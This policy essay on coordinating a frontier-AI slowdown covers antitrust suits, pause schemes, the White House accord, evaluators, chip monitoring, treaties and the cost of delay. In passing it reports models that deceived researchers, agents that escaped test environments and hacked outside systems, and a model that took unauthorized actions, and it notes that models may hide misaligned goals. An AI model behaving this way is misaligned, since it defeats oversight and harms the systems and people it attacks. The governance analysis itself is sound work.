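On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the essay and the endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

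The complaint traces this coordination to the employees' July statement, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, not to a company slowing itself down for safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

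The plaintiffs face two large difficulties. First, they must prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that rivals who merely behave alike have not necessarily made one. Courts can infer an agreement when one company issues an invitation and another accepts it. Altman's "we will do the same" comes close, but he was talking about evaluators, not speed. Second, the plaintiffs must show harm, which is hard because three of the four defendants released nine models in the 12 weeks after the essay.

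No ruling had been reported by early December. But even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers, because a successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the damages. If ten million subscribers had each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei foresaw the problem and wrote that the government would not have to take part in talks between the companies, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence.

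A company can admit evaluators and publish its safety methods without anyone's permission. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much riskier legally. Under Pachocki's November proposal, each company would adopt the same limits individually. That might avoid some of the risk, but a court could still suspect that the companies had agreed on the limits beforehand.

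The Trump administration reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Some of the industry's critics are suspicious too, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

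Congress had been more receptive. Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI at one stage of negotiations over the annual defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption and only one seemed open to it, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." In a famous example from 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own people to vote down a plastic competitor. Another expert thought technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete,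 whereas agencies can withdraw guidance that no longer works. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts it quotes, so their answers are only a rough guide to professional opinion, not to how a judge would rule.

The Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new version to explain when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason. In an earlier Lawfare article, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he asked for similar reassurance about good-faith safety research, arguing that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and the sharing of safety information.

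But guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because federal agencies can promise not to prosecute but can't stop customers and state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress can do that, and it has limited antitrust liability before. Under a 1984 law, companies can register joint research projects, which courts must then judge under the rule of reason, with damages limited to the actual loss. During the pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision with protection from antitrust claims.

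The companies could submit a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge the plan. None of the four appears to have published such a plan, so it is hard to know how much of the delay is due to antitrust law and how much to the companies not having settled on any terms.

### Pledges that take effect together

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds no one until enough parties have signed it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

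An assurance contract removes the danger of stopping alone. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two companies each scored 4 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one signs, the contract never takes effect, so both race and still score 2. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, even if it expects its rival to refuse.

An assurance contract solves the problem of who goes first, but companies would still be tempted to cheat once it is in force. If a company could gain $5 billion by secretly training a better model during a halt, and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be more than $10 billion to deter it.

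The number of signatures required also matters. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had an easier condition and took effect in 2005, but without the United States, then the largest emitter. Hassabis's condition that every company and every country take part would let any one of them block an agreement, as the test ban treaty does. A contract that needed only three of the four companies would take effect more easily, but each company would have reason to hope it could be the one that stayed out.

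Anthropic has come close to offering such a contract. In an essay published by June 2026, its policy institute said the company expected to join a slowdown or a short halt if its closest rivals did the same and it could verify this. According to Felstead, the institute wanted well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Those are the right questions, but Anthropic didn't answer them, so its rivals had no specific terms to sign.

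### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that does answer some of them. They called it coordinated pausing, and it would work like this:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
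4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to control it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in several versions. Felstead thinks the antitrust risk rises with the strength of the companies' commitment to one another:

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
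| Formal agreement | A contract between the companies | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Law | A statute | Very low |

Felstead calls this a quagmire because the features that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal cartel. These include a promise to stop, a duty to warn rivals and a penalty for cheating.

If a company's model fails a test under its own scaling policy, that company stops while its rivals catch up. Under coordinated pausing, the rivals have to stop too, so the failure does less damage to the company's competitive position and the company has less reason to hide it. The company would still lose money, though, and might make its tests too easy, which a shared auditor would help prevent. The scheme also depends on which models count as similar to the one that failed, and a leading company that had nearly finished its next model would argue that it was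 different in important ways.

Coordinated pausing might have applied to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Google and Anthropic would have had to stop work on similar models until someone understood why Astra had tried to deceive researchers. Instead, OpenAI acted alone in canceling Astra, and the other two companies released five models by the end of November. Those models may not have had the same fault, but no outside auditor was responsible for checking.

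### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, President Trump signed an accord with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. A few days earlier, Fortune reported, OpenAI had said that its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time.

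The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
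- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump's voluntary AI safety pact is much weaker than either an assurance contract or a coordinated pause. It does not limit the pace of development, and nothing in it would trigger a halt. The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures, and published accounts of it mention no deadline. The pact creates no new regulatory requirements, and its only enforcers are the companies' own boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the pact mentions no consequences for breaking it, and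 that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description is more accurate. Still, the leaders of Meta and SpaceXAI, which had accepted little outside scrutiny before, have now signed a statement that an outsider should check their companies' controls. The regular meetings could also become a place to negotiate a stronger agreement.

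The president's signature would probably not protect those negotiations from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that propped up the price of gasoline, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gives no immunity. A president's open support is more than tacit approval, but it is not an exemption passed by Congress.

### A law instead of an agreement

A statute would solve the legal problem and provide an enforcer. If the law required developers to stop at certain thresholds, Felstead writes, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. He calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

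Congress has several proposals to choose from. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused to take part. In September 2026, opponents blocked a bill for safety reviews. Amodei's plan, which includes a waiting period and the power to block models, would slow companies down less than the Sanders ban but more than a testing requirement.

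Trump is the most immediate obstacle to all of them. Fortune reports that he rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy." Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so an industry that really wanted a binding slowdown would have to change his mind or find an unusually large majority. The accord makes that harder if members of Congress conclude, as Sacks did, that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

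### Evaluators inside the company

Companies that agreed to slow down would need to know whether their rivals were cheating. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He wants them to check the company's safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Assessing training methods matters for a slowdown because an outsider who sees a model only when it is ready for release can't tell when the company started training it or which older models helped.

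Amodei took the idea from banking. Federal examiners work year-round inside the largest American banks, where they can read internal reports and question staff. Their record is mixed. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012 although it had dozens of resident examiners. Access helps only if somebody acts on what the examiners find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

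The same thing can go wrong at an AI company. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might also have heard those warnings and, unlike an employee, could have told the public or a regulator if the contract allowed it.

Whoever picks and pays the evaluators will influence what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted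 less. AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, which is closer to the arrangement that produced false reports.

Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting outside evaluators since September, with evaluators from three organizations working inside the company. METR's October assessment was useful and sometimes unwelcome to Anthropic, which suggests that METR's evaluators can be independent, but Anthropic also decided which evidence they could publish. Altman has promised that OpenAI will admit evaluators too. The other signatories of the accord have accepted only an outside auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year and see what the company chooses to show. An agreement on pace would require each company to have evaluators whom its rivals trust and who are free to tell those rivals if it cheats.

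### What monitoring computing power can detect

Governments could also check on a halt from outside the companies, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, for example, would use roughly 50 times the computation commonly estimated for GPT-4. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so the run would need about 290,000 of them for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw around 400 megawatts, as much as some 330,000 American homes. A data center that size would be hard to hide from satellites, the power company or the firm that sold the chips.

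It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. A data center that serves millions of customers draws hundreds of megawatts, as does one that trains a large model. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI companies are training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the training runs the company had declared. If 1% of a company's chips were secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But they would find nothing if the secret chips were in a warehouse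 they didn't know about, so the method also needs a reliable register of chips. That would be easier to compile because Nvidia designs most of the best chips and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. Chips already sold, smuggled chips and chips made in China would be harder to count.

Better training methods would weaken this kind of monitoring over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, the run in the example would need about 36,000 chips, an eighth as many, and 50 megawatts of power. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and watching more data centers.

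Chip monitoring would therefore work fairly well for verifying a halt to large training runs, at least for several years. It would be much less useful for a slowdown like Amodei's. If a company promised not to use its newest model in research for 60 days, its data centers would look the same whether or not it kept the promise. Someone inside the company would have to read the logs to check. Neither method would catch a researcher who thought of a better algorithm during the halt and waited to use it.

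### What China has said

The Chinese government says it takes the danger seriously. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, China signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. A year later Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That July his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

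But China's policy is also to spread AI through its economy as fast as possible. In an August 2025 plan, the government set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China does not offer in any of these statements to slow the development of more capable models.

Chinese companies have taken a similar approach. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments in 2024 and has kept building more capable models, including GLM-5.3. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments covering testing and transparency. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Chinese executives have rarely said that their own products might kill everyone, so continuing to build them conflicts less with their public statements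 than it does for American executives.

China has practical reasons to be wary of an American offer. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China to give itself time to slow down, and a call for restraint is less persuasive from a country that is trying to hold China back. But China would lose less from a halt than the United States, which is ahead, because American progress would stop too. The United States could also offer to relax the chip controls in return for inspections, though chips are hard to take back if the agreement later fails.

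One modest first step under discussion, reported by TechSpot in September 2026, is for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement about nuclear accidents in September 1971, eight months before they signed their first limits on missiles. Such warnings would not slow AI development, but they could prevent a panicked response if a group of AI agents escaped from one country and attacked systems in the other. The arrangement works only if both sides use it, and China has sometimes refused calls. Its defense minister declined one from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

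### From narrow bans to a treaty

Amodei suggests several levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, and ABC News lists them from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest to agree on. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

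The comparison gives some hope that rivals will want an agreement, since enemies made those treaties, but less hope that they could verify one. The superpowers agreed to cap their missiles partly because each could count the other's silos by satellite, and satellites can't show how fast an AI company is improving its algorithms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match for the agreement Amodei thinks is easiest, a ban on using AI for biological weapons. That ban is meant to reinforce the convention and would be about as hard to verify. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for years after signing it.

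The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, wants a treaty based on what inspectors can count. Its November 2025 draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. The coalition would monitor runs above 10²², and countries would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into registered facilities. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a secret cluster of that size would be of little use to a cheater. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

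This would be far easier to verify than a speed limit, but it would require much more. Companies would have to give up training anything close to their current models, and governments would have to police research, which people can do with a whiteboard. Enforcement would ultimately depend on whether powerful countries were willing to act against one that refused. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

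In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on that kind of threat without a treaty. They expected rival states to deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's projects, for example by hacking them. The states would not need to trust one another. But a country can sabotage only the projects it can find, and if it mistook an ordinary data center for a dangerous project, it might start the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent.

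The institute concedes that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Some of its verification measures would also be useful for weaker agreements. A register of chips and a tested method of inspecting them would help to verify a six-month pause as well as a permanent ban, and governments could start developing these measures before deciding which agreement they want.

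## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

A slowdown by one company or by all of them is worthwhile only if people use the extra time well. Amodei rejected the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought nobody could do that. By 2026 researchers had several plans for using extra time, but these need anywhere from a few weeks to more than ten years.

### What researchers would do with the time

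Repairs take the least time. After two incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold that summer while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment" (Heath, *Will Anthropic slow down*, 2026).

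Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, wants about a decade. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he divides the safety work into stages:

1. Researchers build controls for AI systems they don't yet trust. Independently trained models watch one another, and teams of testers keep attacking the defenses.
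2. They use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to make AI researchers that are as good as the best humans and honest.
3. They put huge numbers of these AI researchers to work on alignment.
4. With the results, they build systems whose safety people can understand or even prove.

Kokotajlo thinks three months is far from enough. A clever model that realized its goals were not the intended ones might hide them, so testers can't count on seeing a failure in time to fix it. Developers may also have to abandon training runs and start again, perhaps several times. Some safeguards also make all later work slower or more expensive. Heath reports that OpenAI's extra monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

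He doubts that human researchers could finish the work even in a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as humans might finish it in a few years, but someone would first have to make them trustworthy. Even if governments followed his plan, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a delay to make people smarter, because they think today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve alignment. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects that doing this by improving biological brains would take well over a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer might be quicker, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

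### More time, more staff or better models

Adding staff can substitute for some of a delay, but not all. Suppose researchers on a year-long safety project spend four months waiting for training runs to finish and eight months on work they can divide up. Twice as many people would finish the project in eight months. Ten times as many would need almost five, and no number of people could finish in less than four. AI systems that did the research faster would run into the same limit unless they also had more computing power for their experiments.

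Better models also help because researchers can study faults in them that weaker models don't have. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the actual system that worries them. They would learn very quickly for some weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about a year, and then more and more slowly as they ran out of easy problems.

If he is right, a month's delay just before the dangerous point is more useful than a month's delay today. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough plan along these lines for a careful company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would keep going until its models could take over most AI research, then stop improving them and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The plan acknowledges that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome, because such a short lead doesn't add much safety.

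The blog post *Pause For Thought* calls a well-timed stop of this kind a surgical pause. If China were two years behind, the West would stop just before the dangerous point and resume slightly less than two years later. Nobody knows exactly where that point is or how far behind China is, so a company that waits for the perfect moment may miss it.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* avoids the problem of when to pause by proposing to spread the progress made in 2025 over five to ten years, starting as soon as possible. One reader replied that the right speed is just as hard to choose as the right moment. Another suggested a staircase, in which developers stop at each level until scientists understand the existing models. Carlsmith also prefers repeated checks to one long pause. The staircase seems the best of these ideas because it gives researchers new models to study without letting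 them fall further behind.

### Chips and methods that pile up

A halt could also make the next stage of development more dangerous. If companies stop training larger models while chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first training run after the halt could be far larger than the last one before it. People who discuss AI policy call this stored-up potential an overhang. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden jumps in capability are especially dangerous because developers have less time to notice and correct problems.

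The size of the jump depends mostly on the length of the halt. The table below shows how much useful computing power would grow by the end of the halt, assuming that the supply of chips doubles every year and that, as estimated earlier, every eight months better methods halve the computing power a model needs.

| Length of the halt | If only chips pile up | If chips and methods pile up |
|---|---|---|
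| Six weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Two years | 4 times | 32 times |

The objection therefore has little force against a delay like Anthropic's six weeks, or against any halt by one company, since its rivals would be using the new chips and methods all along. It is strongest against a halt that covers everyone, lasts for years, restricts only training and ends on a fixed date. Chip production would probably continue during such a halt, since companies would still need chips to run the models they were already selling.

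A two-year halt would postpone dangerous AI by the full two years if companies merely resumed at the old pace, and not at all if they caught up completely, although researchers would still have had two years to study the older models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely delay somewhere between these extremes, without specifying how long. It points out that a very large training run goes better if the company has done a smaller one first, so companies would not recover all the lost progress.

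There is little historical support for the worry that AI would leap forward after a pause. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had done so after a stoppage and found no clear case. Land speed records came closest, but that jump did not last and few people were working on them. This is only partly reassuring, because few technologies have had inputs that grew as fast as AI's.

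Governments could also prevent most of the jump by ending the halt gradually. If available computing power grew 32-fold during a two-year halt, they could then let companies double the size of their largest training run every three months. Five doublings would use up the extra computing power in 15 months. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a gradually rising limit as one remedy.

Kokotajlo worries more about an agreement that collapses. Countries that went back to racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. He proposes that each side build its new data centers where the other could destroy them without killing anyone, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. That would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement, but investors seem unlikely to pay for a data center on those terms.

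### The lives lost to a year's delay

If AI would save lives, some people would die because of a delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and only people now alive count, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number on average (0.0075 × 8 billion), so the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk by that much. Carlsmith, who uses the same figures, thinks a year of safety work could easily achieve this reduction, at least in the first few years.

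The true figure is slightly lower, because a delay postpones cures only if AI would not have caused extinction. If the chance of extinction is 20%, the delay leads to those deaths in only 80% of cases, so cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points is enough to offset them.

The cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay is also smaller if AI would prevent fewer deaths. If it would prevent only a third of deaths, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough. New drugs still have to pass clinical trials, so AI that arrives a year late might delay some cures by only a few months.

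Age also matters, because most of the people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill every child. If better medicine would give the people it saved 15 more years on average, and extinction would take 40 years from everyone, the figure falls to 0.28 points (0.75 × 15 ÷ 40). But if superintelligence could stop people from aging, old and young would have about the same amount to gain, and the figure would return to roughly 0.75.

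Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference, because extinction would prevent them from being born and an ordinary year's deaths would not. On this view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity before superintelligence could prevent it. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance of this each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

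| What counts, and what AI would do | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive, and AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Only people now alive, and AI would prevent a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| Only people now alive, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| All future generations, and AI would end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |

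People who agree about ethics can still disagree about a delay, because whether it can do this much good depends on how large the danger is to begin with. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a year of work would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to meet the requirement in the first row. If the risk is 0.5%, no safety work could justify the year on those terms, because even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

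An earlier attempt at this calculation, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggested that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, a result that surprised Binder. Carlsmith similarly warns campaigners against demanding near-certainty before a halt ends, because waiting has its own dangers.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them longer lives on average as long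 as the chance of extinction is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If AI added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

Waiting is usually an option too, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of extinction from launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

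If the starting risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 1% of its current level each year, waiting isn't worthwhile. At 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if the risk halves each year, but is only 1.3 years at 90% a year, because the work is soon done.

These answers depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but implies 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Carlsmith thinks this rate is much too high. At 0.75%, the best delay rises from eight months to more than 11 years. That is too long, because a constant rate of 0.75% implies that people would live another 133 years on average. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best delay lies between these two figures, and the model can't be used to narrow the range much further.

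His more detailed models add the safety windfall, and they often recommend a pause of months or a few years once the system exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends when a rival catches up, while a government ban might never end, or might exempt the military and push the work there. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

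Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and doesn't mention consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Other critics in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* added that a badly aligned AI, or a tyrant with an obedient one, could do worse than kill everyone, and that research on aging might lengthen lives without superintelligence.

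Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it, and that governments do care more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. He agreed that progress against aging would justify waiting longer. His critics are right that few people hold that view in its pure form. For example, parents who would accept a risky operation for themselves might refuse it if it could also kill their children and end humanity.

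Bostrom may disagree less than he seems to with those who want a slowdown now. He wants the pause to come late in AI development, but Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away. If Amodei is right, the time for Bostrom's pause is already near.

### The biologists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held back after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that might make bacteria resistant to new antibiotics.

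As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and replaced most of the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Harmless experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while risky ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Researchers still had to develop those bacteria, which were not ready until 1976. That year the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders. It later relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

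The main part of the biologists' pause lasted seven months. They knew what they would do with the time, and they could carry on with most of their other research. They also had little money to lose, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard had less success in 1939. German chemists had just split the uranium atom, and he realized that if this released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists stop publishing such results to keep them from Nazi Germany, though he did not ask them to stop their research.

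Szilard persuaded several colleagues in America to keep their fission results secret, and British physicists were willing to help. But in March 1939 Joliot-Curie's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. When the Americans formally proposed secrecy at the end of that month, Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Americans gave up on secrecy and published too. Within days, German scientists had alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb.

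Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had begun, when American journals agreed to send papers on uranium to a committee that could hold them back. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

| | DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Fission results, 1939 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
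|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Probably a few dozen laboratories | A handful of research groups | About five American companies, and later several Chinese ones |
| What they stood to lose | Some research time | Credit for a major discovery | Revenue that exceeds $65 billion a year at Anthropic alone |
| Length | Seven months for most of the experiments | Indefinite, but abandoned within three months | From six weeks to more than a decade |
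| How anyone could check | Colleagues, journals and grant-givers | Anyone could read the journals | Evaluators and chip monitoring, both still incomplete |

Szilard had fewer people to persuade, yet his attempt failed and the other worked. He was asking for more, because a physicist who kept quiet could lose credit for the discovery to one who didn't, and the silence had no end date. AI companies are in a similar position, with far more money at stake.

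AI companies also don't depend on a funder that could enforce limits on their research, as the biologists did. A laboratory that ignored the 1976 guidelines could lose its grant, whereas the largest AI companies pay for much of their research from their own revenue and can raise the rest from investors. Nvidia could refuse to sell them chips, but it earns more when they train larger models. The US government has more power over them, and in 2026 it used some of that power to slow the release of a model, but it didn't stop anyone from training the next one.
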